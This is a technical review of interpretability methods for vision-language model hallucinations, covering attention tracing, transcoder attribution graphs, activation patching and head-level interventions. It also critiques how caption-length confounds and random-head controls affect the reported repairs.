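It may be possible to explain attention without SAEs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* compares contrasting cases to split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. In language models, this method finds components for categories of things and for binding, which links items that belong together. Binding fails when a model gives one car the colour of another, but the method has not yet been shown to explain such an error in a picture.

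### Following attention back to the picture

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method that follows attention in vision-language models directly, without naming features. It is designed for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In these models, a detail of the picture may affect a word of the reasoning, which then affects the answer. In one example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when the researchers counted only its direct contribution to the answer. It rose to 51st when they followed the strongest path through the reasoning, and to 2nd when they added up all the paths.

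VTRACE first measures how much each token contributes to the attention output at each later token. It then subtracts the average contribution for that token's type, image or text, to isolate what is specific to the patch or word. Finally, it adds up direct and indirect contributions with the same kind of series that attribution graphs use for influence, but with an adjustable factor that sets the weight of longer paths.

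Text tokens tend to get higher scores than image tokens, so VTRACE corrects the balance by hiding each kind of input. Let $D_I$ be the drop in the log-probability of the response when the picture is hidden, $D_T$ the drop when the text prompt is hidden, and $D_{IT}$ the drop when both are. The contribution of the picture is:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

If the drops were 2 for the picture, 3 for the text and 6 for both, the picture would contribute 2.5 and the text 3.5, so the picture's share would be 42%. A low share on a question about the picture would suggest that the response relied mostly on the text, which could be useful for debugging.

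To test the rankings, Yuan and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance and recorded how quickly the original response became unlikely. A lower average likelihood means a better ranking. Across six sets of visual questions, removing both image and text tokens gave VTRACE an average score 18% lower than the next best method. When they removed only image tokens, VTRACE scored 0.398 on responses with wrong answers and 0.333 on those with right ones, compared with 0.424 and 0.377 for the best alternative. Tracing a whole response took about a quarter of a second, far less than building an attribution graph for an image.

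VTRACE could show that the answer "red" drew on the right-hand car, but it wouldn't explain why the model attended to that car, because it takes the attention weights as given. It also discards negative contributions, so it would hide evidence against the answer. It counts only contributions from earlier tokens to later ones, so it would need changes for Gemma, whose image tokens attend to one another in both directions. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

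### Features that were switched off

An attribution graph shows only active features. With Yang and colleagues' transcoders, the graph leaves out more than 99.9% of the features at each position. Most of the omitted features are irrelevant, but some may be inactive because something suppressed them, and that suppression can cause the error.

Suppose someone asks about the colour of a dog's collar when the dog has no collar, and the model answers "red". The model might have a feature for "I can't tell", like the "can't answer" features in Haiku. The question contributes 3 to this feature's score, and the features for a dog contribute −4 because dogs in photographs often wear collars. The score is −1, so ReLU sets the activation to zero and the feature disappears from the graph, along with both edges into it. Without the dog features, its activation would have been 3, and if its connection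 to the logit for "red" had a strength of −2, it would have lowered that logit by 6. The graph would show only what supported "red", so a researcher might try to weaken those features when the real problem was that the dog features had suppressed the "I can't tell" feature.

A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but finding a candidate among millions is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts and examining features that are active in at least one of them. This is how they found the suppressed features in the comparison between Michael Jordan and an invented person. In the collar example, a researcher could look for another picture of a dog without a collar where the model answers that it can't see one, then check which features are active there but not in the first picture.

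This works only if the model sometimes gives the right response. A model that always names a colour would provide no useful pair, and might not have a feature for "I can't tell". The two pictures also differ in other ways, so many of the listed features will be unrelated to the error. Strengthening each candidate on the original picture would show which ones make the model stop naming a colour.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones switch on, which doesn't need a second prompt. In the example, removing the dog features would reveal the refusal feature. If several groups of features suppressed it, removing any one group might not switch it on.

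Yang and colleagues' transcoders keep only the top 48 features, so they can also hide a feature that nothing suppressed, because other features ranked higher. No negative edge would record this, so even a graph that included the feature couldn't show which others had displaced it.

### When the explanation stops at an error node

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters and mixed capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see the features for refusing but couldn't trace what had activated them.

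They weren't surprised, because the scrambled text was unlike the text that the transcoder had learned to reproduce. Unusual pictures could cause the same problem. Yang and colleagues' training data probably contain very few hands with six fingers, and the challenging pictures in HaloQuest may be just as unfamiliar. So the transcoders may work worst in the cases where we most need a trace.

Error nodes could also make the model seem to ignore a picture that it used. In the earlier invented graph, the image embedding had a total influence of 0.92 on the answer, most of it through the hand feature. If the transcoder had no feature for this unusual hand, the hand's contribution to "five" would come from an error node instead. The influence of the image embedding would fall to 0.37, and that of the error nodes would rise from 0.08 to 0.63. The model's computation would be the same, but a researcher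 might conclude that it relied on a learned association instead of the picture. Hiding the picture, as VTRACE does, avoids this mistake because the test doesn't depend on the transcoder.

Yang and colleagues don't report how much of the influence in their graphs comes from error nodes, and we can't work it out from the quality of the fit. Draye and colleagues report that their cross-layer transcoders explain only about 70% to 80% of the variance in two text models, yet about 80% of the influence on the answer traces back to the input rather than to error nodes. A transcoder could also fit well on average but have a large error on the one token that matters.

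Comparing the influence of error nodes for ordinary and unusual pictures would show how serious this is. HaloQuest includes computer-generated pictures, whose style could cause errors regardless of their content, so the comparison should start with its real photographs. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which builds a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, also uses only HaloQuest's non-synthetic pictures. If the errors were large, the obvious remedy would be adding unusual pictures to the transcoders' training data. A larger dictionary might also help.

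### What happened inside the vision encoder

If the vision encoder merges two objects or drops a small detail, the graph for Gemma 3 4B starts from an image representation that already contains the error. The first sign of the error in the graph will be a feature in the language model, such as the hand feature in the six-finger case. Changing that feature can't restore the lost detail.

Extending the trace into the encoder would require transcoders for its MLPs too. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained such transcoders for CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). CLIP is an older encoder that, like SigLIP, learned by matching pictures with text. It has 12 layers and uses a class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole picture. The researchers classify a picture by comparing this vector with text vectors for the names of the possible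 classes.

Researchers replaced CLIP's original MLPs with transcoders and measured how often the model still chose the right class. The table gives the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 version on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| MLPs replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 layers | 80.72% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 layers | 80.72% | 80.44% |
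| Last 9 layers | 80.78% | 75.36% |
| All 12 layers | 80.86% | 68.90% |

The transcoders worked very well for the class token but poorly for image patches in the early layers. The poor results on patches matter more for Gemma, because its language part receives averaged patch vectors and no class token. Smaller patches seem to make the task easier. In CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, replacing every MLP with a transcoder lowered accuracy only from 84.34% to 80.94%. Gemma's patches are slightly smaller still, but errors could build up over its encoder's 27 layers.

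Chatzoudis and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's features contributed to the final MLP output, and tested the ranking by removing layers from that calculation:

| Layers included in the final MLP output | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.54% | 61.31% | 43.26% |
| All except the highest-ranked | 74.94% | 59.68% | 42.98% |
| Only the four highest-ranked | 80.56% | 59.96% | 43.02% |

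The paper concludes that a few layers largely determine the output. The ImageNet-100 results support this, since removing one layer lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and keeping only four didn't lower it at all. The other results are less clear. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the best four layers hurt performance almost as much as removing the best one, and on COCO neither change had much effect on accuracy. Removing a randomly chosen layer would have been a useful comparison.

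Even a perfect ranking would show only which layers mattered, while someone debugging the six-finger error needs to know which features on which patches lost the information about the finger. The study also leaves out attention, which carries information between patches. A complete graph of Gemma's encoder would be very large. With 48 active features per patch and layer, its 4,096 patches and 27 layers could produce about 5.3 million activations, roughly 13 times as many as the image tokens produce in the language part. For now, a probe like the one suggested for the six-finger picture is more practical.

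### Near-duplicate features in neighbouring layers

Yang and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate features are a bigger problem for images than for text because image tokens are so dense with information. These duplicates can make a test of a suspected cause misleading. If ten similar hand features support the answer "five" and a researcher switches off only one, the answer may hardly change, and the hand features could seem irrelevant.

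Long chains of duplicates also make it easier to lose the path. Ameisen and colleagues point out that one missing feature can break a chain and stop the researcher from tracing it any further. They compared the two types of transcoder on their 18-layer text model, with 10 million features for each type:

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
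| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness score is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or embeddings and not from errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that starts at the embeddings and reaches the answer without passing through an error node. In the invented graph, the five feature gets 10% of its input from an error node, while the hand feature and the logit get none. Their influences are 0.80, 0.55 and 1, so the completeness score is:

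$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.55 + 1}{0.80 + 0.55 + 1} = 0.97$$

The replacement score is 0.92, the total influence of the image embedding.

The two types of transcoder have similar completeness scores because they explain each step about equally well. Their replacement scores differ much more, probably because the per-layer paths have more steps at which an error can enter. If 80% of the input is explained at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% is still explained at the end ($0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$). For the per-layer paths, with 78% explained at each of 3.7 steps, the result is about 40%. These figures are close to the reported replacement scores, but the calculation is rough, and Ameisen and colleagues illustrate path length and the two scores with different prompts.

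The shorter paths of cross-layer transcoders can leave out interactions between features as well as duplicates. In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, and then the two kinds of feature repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this mutual strengthening. A false association, such as one between a building and the wrong city, could develop in the same way. A researcher using the cross-layer graph might then try to correct it at one early layer, unaware that later layers would restore it.

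It's also unclear how much cross-layer transcoders would help with pictures. In CLIP, they were no more accurate than per-layer ones. With every MLP replaced, they scored 68.90% on ImageNet-100, compared with 70.10% for the per-layer version. Chatzoudis and colleagues also found that the output for image patches came mostly from features in the same layer, so there may be fewer long chains to shorten. But they studied an encoder, and image tokens may behave differently in Gemma's language model.

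Another obstacle is the size of a cross-layer transcoder, which needs a separate set of output weights for every later layer that a feature writes to. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4. A cross-layer version of Yang and colleagues' transcoders for Gemma, built the same way, would have about 264 billion weights, roughly nine times as many as the per-layer set. With the smaller number of features that Damianos and colleagues used, it would still have about 66 billion. Grouping duplicates by hand takes much less compute and keeps the order of the layers visible, but it depends on the researcher finding every duplicate.

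## Has finding the faulty part led to a repair?

Neither of the two papers that trace Gemma 3 4B with transcoders reduces hallucinations on a benchmark. Yang and colleagues write that circuits take so much human effort that they are hard to use for fine-tuning or even to evaluate quantitatively. Damianos and colleagues used their graphs to detect hallucinated answers, not to correct them. The closest result to a transcoder repair comes from *DifFRACT*, where suppressing traced features made an image generator use the requested colour more often.

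Researchers have got further with repairs by looking for faulty attention heads or whole sublayers, which are coarser units than features. In five recent studies, they changed the parts they found and measured hallucinations before and after.

### Finding a part by restoring it

The main tool is activation patching, also called causal tracing. Palit, Pandey and colleagues adapted it from text-only models to BLIP, an early vision-language model, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Che and colleagues used a form of it to study counting.

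The version that Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* needs three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model sees a photograph and a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and the researchers record its internal vectors and the probability of "yes". In the corrupted run, they add noise to the photograph, which lowers that probability. The patched run uses the noisy photograph again, but the researchers restore the output of one component to its value from the clean run. The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

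$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if the probability of "yes" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run, the recovery rate is 0.5.

Li and colleagues did this with 500 photographs in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. At the last token of the prompt, restoring the attention output had its strongest effect in the middle layers. A high recovery rate shows that a component carries information about the object, but not that it causes hallucinations.

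In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of errors by comparing patching results for correct and hallucinated answers. They gave five models 1,000 questions each from the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. They identified a grounding pathway, made up of the attention and MLP sublayers that had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and a hallucination pathway, made up of those that had a larger effect when it hallucinated. The two pathways together contained between 26 and 48 sublayers in each model.

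### Switching off the parts behind an error

Liu and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the hallucination pathway by a factor below one. They chose the factor using 100 questions and tested it on 400 others. Hallucinations fell by between 40% (LLaVA-v1.6) and 76% (Llama-3.2-Vision), while accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. In LLaVA, weakening all 30 sublayers of the pathway lowered accuracy by nine points, so the researchers weakened only the ten strongest. LLaVA's hallucination rate then fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers.

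The same settings also helped on some questions from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. On questions about relations between objects, three of the five models hallucinated 36% to 47% less. On questions about attributes, only two improved noticeably, by 17% and 23%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attribute errors may come from imprecise visual information rather than learned expectations about which things go together. They present the intervention as a test of causes, not a ready fix.

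Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied a narrower error, in which a model accepts a wrong number from the user. For example, the user asks it to describe the four waterlilies in a picture that shows three. Three models often corrected the number when there were up to four objects. With more objects, they repeated the user's number increasingly often, reaching 80% to 90% of cases, even though they had counted the objects correctly when asked directly.

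The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average value and recorded how often the answer switched to the true count. They then replaced the outputs of the best three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the best ten in the other two models. As a control, they used the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Wrong number repeated, original | After removing random heads | After removing chosen heads | True count given, original | After removing chosen heads |
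|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Rudman and colleagues describe this as a reduction of at least 40%. The table shows falls of 41 to 54 percentage points, or 84% to 97% of the original errors. Removing the same heads also cut the error rate from 80–99% to 5–45% when the user named the wrong colour. The side effects were small. The largest was a fall from 100% to 96% for Qwen2-VL on a sentence-copying task.

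This comes closest to a repair because the models gave more right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. They already had the right count, and removing a few attention heads stopped the number in the user's prompt from replacing it. But the prompt for the six-fingered hand contained no number to copy, so these heads may have nothing to do with Gemma's answer.

*Where Hallucinations Live* (Hegde, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined models that use vector quantisation, which replaces each image vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. The language part of the model therefore receives a picture as a series of discrete codes, much like words. Gemma 3 doesn't use vector quantisation. The researchers patched 25 models and found ten in which attention in the first layer passed on a disturbance from the image codes that persisted into much later layers.

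The researchers tested whether quantisation was the cause by training two versions of the connection between LLaVA-1.6's vision encoder and its language model, with the same data and training time. Only the version with a codebook developed the pattern. It answered "yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions, compared with 13.7% for the version without one. Setting the first layer's attention output to zero lowered the codebook version's rate to 14.1%.

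The same change made little difference to the original LLaVA-1.6 and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE by 34.3 points. It made Liquid, one of the ten models with the pattern, stop answering "yes" and write empty captions. A score that counted only false "yes" answers would make this look like a complete repair, so Hegde and colleagues require a repaired model to still distinguish present objects from absent ones.

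### Repaired, or only more cautious?

A milder version of Liquid's failure could affect any of these results. Every false "yes" that a model avoids should raise its accuracy on POPE. About half of the questions concern objects that are in the picture, so if a model hallucinates less but its accuracy does not rise, it must be missing more of those objects. The models in which Liu and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy therefore became more reluctant to say "yes", at least in part.

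Researchers usually measure hallucination in captions with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those people have labelled in the picture. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. If ten captions contain 40 object mentions, and three of the captions contain all six hallucinated mentions, CHAIRs is 30% and CHAIRi is 15%. CHAIR can count a real object as a hallucination if nobody labelled it.

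Shorter captions lower CHAIRs even when the model is no better at recognizing objects. If each mention has an independent 10% chance of being false, a caption with six mentions has a 47% chance of containing at least one false mention, while a caption with three has a 27% chance. The results therefore need to include caption length and object recall, the share of the labelled objects that the captions mention.

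In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) report finding the faulty part of a model and repairing it. They looked for attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the picture dropped around hallucinated words, then removed the candidates one at a time to see which affected the probability of those words. This left 32 of the model's 1,024 heads. They then trained a small set of extra weights for these heads so that the model would prefer human captions to its own hallucinated ones.

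They also added a rule that lowers the logits of object words during generation when the 32 heads give the image tokens less than 8% of their attention on average. The reduction is ten times the shortfall, so at 3% attention the logit of each object word drops by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Li and colleagues took a different approach to the same model and strengthened useful information instead of suppressing errors. During each run, they took the attention outputs $a^{(k)}$ at the last token from the three layers with the highest recovery rates, and added them to the output of later layers with high recovery rates:

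$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda \sum_{k<l} RR_k\, a^{(k)}$$

They rescaled the result to its original length and did the same with the MLP outputs. The method needs no training and hardly slows the model down.

The table shows the results for captions, with the value for the original model first.

| Study and model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
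| Sandhu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.0% → 23.0% | 15.6% → 9.6% | 78% → 70% | 61 → 30 |
| Hegde and colleagues, VILA-U | 35.8% → 17.6% | 10.3% → 7.1% | 58.5% → 51.6% | 158 → 78 |
| Li and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8% → 34.6% | 15.9% → 11.5% | 77.3% → 78.2% | 93 → 96 |

(Li and colleagues print the formulas for CHAIRs and CHAIRi the wrong way round, but their figures fit the usual definitions.)

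In the first two studies, the captions became about half as long and left out more of the real objects. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the model learned to be brief because the human captions in their training data were short. They tried to control for length by giving both versions of the model the same token limit. With a limit of 128 tokens, CHAIRs was 51.3% for the original model and 21.5% for the changed one, but the original's captions were still nearly twice as long.

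Comparing the models at different token limits matches their caption lengths more closely. The changed model averaged 44 words with a limit of 128 tokens, and the original averaged 50 words with a limit of 64. CHAIRs was 21.5% for the changed model and 28.0% for the original, and CHAIRi was 9.2% and 10.7%. Most of the apparent gain seen when both models had a 128-token limit disappears. This comparison may favour the original model, since cutting its captions short keeps only their openings, where it probably describes the most obvious objects. Even so, length seems to explain much of the improvement.

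Hegde and colleagues corrected for length more directly by cutting each of VILA-U's original captions to the length of the new caption for the same picture. This lowered the original captions' CHAIRi from 10.3% to 9.5%. The new captions' CHAIRi was 7.1%, so their shorter length accounts for only about a quarter of the total reduction.

The average number of object mentions per caption fell from 6.02 to 5.38. Combined with the CHAIRi figures, this implies that each caption lost roughly 0.24 false mentions and 0.40 true ones. About 37% of the lost mentions were therefore false, compared with 10% of all the original mentions. The change removed false mentions much more often than random deletion would have, but it still removed more true mentions than false ones. Leaving out low-confidence objects could produce the same pattern even if the model recognized objects in the picture no better than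 before.

The results from Li and colleagues are harder to explain by the model simply becoming more cautious. Captions stayed the same length and mentioned slightly more of the real objects, while the share containing a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) fell by 18 points. More than a third of the captions still contained one.

### Do the studies agree on the cause?

The studies explain hallucinations differently. Rudman and colleagues blame heads that copy the user's words. Two of their models share a language part but process images differently, and five of the ten most important heads were the same in both, which suggests that the copying comes from the language part. Hegde and colleagues blame training with image codes, and the effect of that training persisted after they gave VILA-U a new connection without a codebook. Li and colleagues suggest that visual information fades in the later layers,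 and Sandhu and colleagues choose heads that lose attention to the picture.

These accounts don't contradict one another, because the researchers studied different errors in different models. The same model could copy a wrong number from the question and also make too little use of the picture when writing a long caption. Knowing that a model hallucinates is therefore not enough to identify a single repair.

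Liu and colleagues argue for a more general cause. In all five models, restoring parts of the grounding pathway pushed the model towards the right answer on questions it had answered correctly, and towards the wrong answer on questions where it had hallucinated. They conclude that when a model hallucinates, the parts that normally represent visual evidence have come to support its expectations, and that the evidence itself isn't missing. But for the hallucinated questions, the restored values come from a clean run in which the model gave the wrong answer. Restoring any component that carries the model's decision would push it towards that answer, whatever caused the error, so the reversal is only weak evidence about the cause.

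All five studies intervene in the language part of the model, so they couldn't have found a fault in the vision encoder. Their success with some hallucinations doesn't rule out the encoder as the cause of others, such as the missing sixth finger.

The exact location of the faulty parts also varies between models. When Liu and colleagues lined up the layers by relative depth, the broad patterns were similar across models, but the details correlated only weakly (0.33 at most). The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 were no more alike than unrelated models. None of the five studies includes Gemma 3 4B, so a researcher who wanted to repair it would have to locate its faulty parts from scratch.

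### Would other parts have worked as well?

A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because changing some other part might have had the same effect. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested this with heads that attend to relevant parts of a picture. They used 12 methods to select sets of 100 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B and ran two tests on each set. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend either to the part of the picture with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the picture.

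None of the 12 sets steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. The best set scored 0.173, while individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Comparing a chosen set with a single random one could therefore show a large advantage or disadvantage by chance.

Masking gave much clearer results. The random sets scored close to zero on average, while two of the chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, 17 to 19 standard deviations higher. The model depended on these heads, yet redirecting their attention worked no better than redirecting that of random heads. Kadir and Sonntag also cite Hase and colleagues (2023) for the point that the component a researcher locates may not be the best one to edit.

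These findings weaken some of the five repairs more than others. Rudman and colleagues removed heads, which is closer to masking than to steering. Removing the chosen heads lowered the error rate by 41 to 54 points, compared with 2 to 6 for random heads, so the particular random heads picked are unlikely to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues tried random sublayers in three models, and hallucinations increased slightly on average.

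Sandhu and colleagues trained one random set of 32 heads on the same data. On 200 pictures, CHAIRs was 40.0% after training the random heads, no better than the original model, and 10.0% after training the chosen heads. This supports their choice of heads, but they tried only one random set, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between sets. Training is also a different intervention from either of Kadir and Sonntag's. Sandhu and colleagues don't explain why the 10.0% is so far below the 26.5% that training the chosen heads achieved on the main set of 400 pictures.

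Li and colleagues compared different ranges of layers but did not test random ones. On the hardest POPE questions, accuracy was 79.0% for the original model and 85.2% with their method. It was 78.5% when they applied the method only to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they applied it only to the last ten. The middle layers clearly matter, but random middle layers might have done nearly as well as the ones that patching identified. Accuracy fell only to 84.4% when they ignored the recovery rates in setting how strongly each layer contributed.

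### What could a named feature add?

The coarser methods show where to intervene but reveal little about what the part does. Rudman and colleagues found no consistent pattern in what the attention heads they had identified attended to, so they had to infer the heads' function from the models' answers. After the change, Janus-Pro copied the format of the user's number less often, while Qwen2-VL copied it more often. The researchers leave the reason for this difference to future work.

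A feature with a reliable name could help a researcher choose a remedy. If tracing and further tests confirmed that a feature for the look of a five-fingered hand was overriding good evidence of a sixth finger, the researcher could weaken that feature or train the model on more unusual hands. Unlike a list of 32 heads, the name would also indicate what to check for damage, such as whether the model could still count the fingers on ordinary hands.

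But a trace would not explain why the heads in these studies attend where they do, because it holds attention fixed. A trace would be better suited to studying false knowledge, since other research links stored facts more closely to MLPs, which transcoders replace. None of the five studies tries to correct a wrong fact a model has learned.

Changing one feature may also achieve too little. Liu and colleagues found that restoring a whole pathway had, on average, only about a third of the effect expected from summing the effects of its parts, which suggests that many parts carry the same information. They also adjusted the hallucination pathway along a fixed direction, which is similar to changing a single feature. One way of choosing the direction reduced hallucinations less than weakening whole components did, and another did not reduce them. The most important direction captured only 45%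 to 69% of the variation in the signal they associated with hallucination, so a feature-based repair would probably need to change several features at once.

The two methods also need very different amounts of computing time. Liu and colleagues analysed each model in under 24 hours on one H200 GPU, including patching on 1,000 questions. Yang and colleagues needed about 480 GPU-hours to train their transcoders, and most other vision-language models would need new ones. Analysing the features in a single graph took another 20 GPU-hours, about as much as Liu and colleagues used to locate a whole model's hallucination pathway.

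A feature-level repair would therefore have to do something that methods that take less work can't. Researchers could test this by using patching to find the layers involved in a common error, then tracing features only in those layers. They would compare weakening the traced features with weakening the whole sublayers and with weakening many random sets of equally active features. If weakening the traced features removed as many hallucinations but preserved more of the real objects at the same caption length, the extra detail would have improved the repair.
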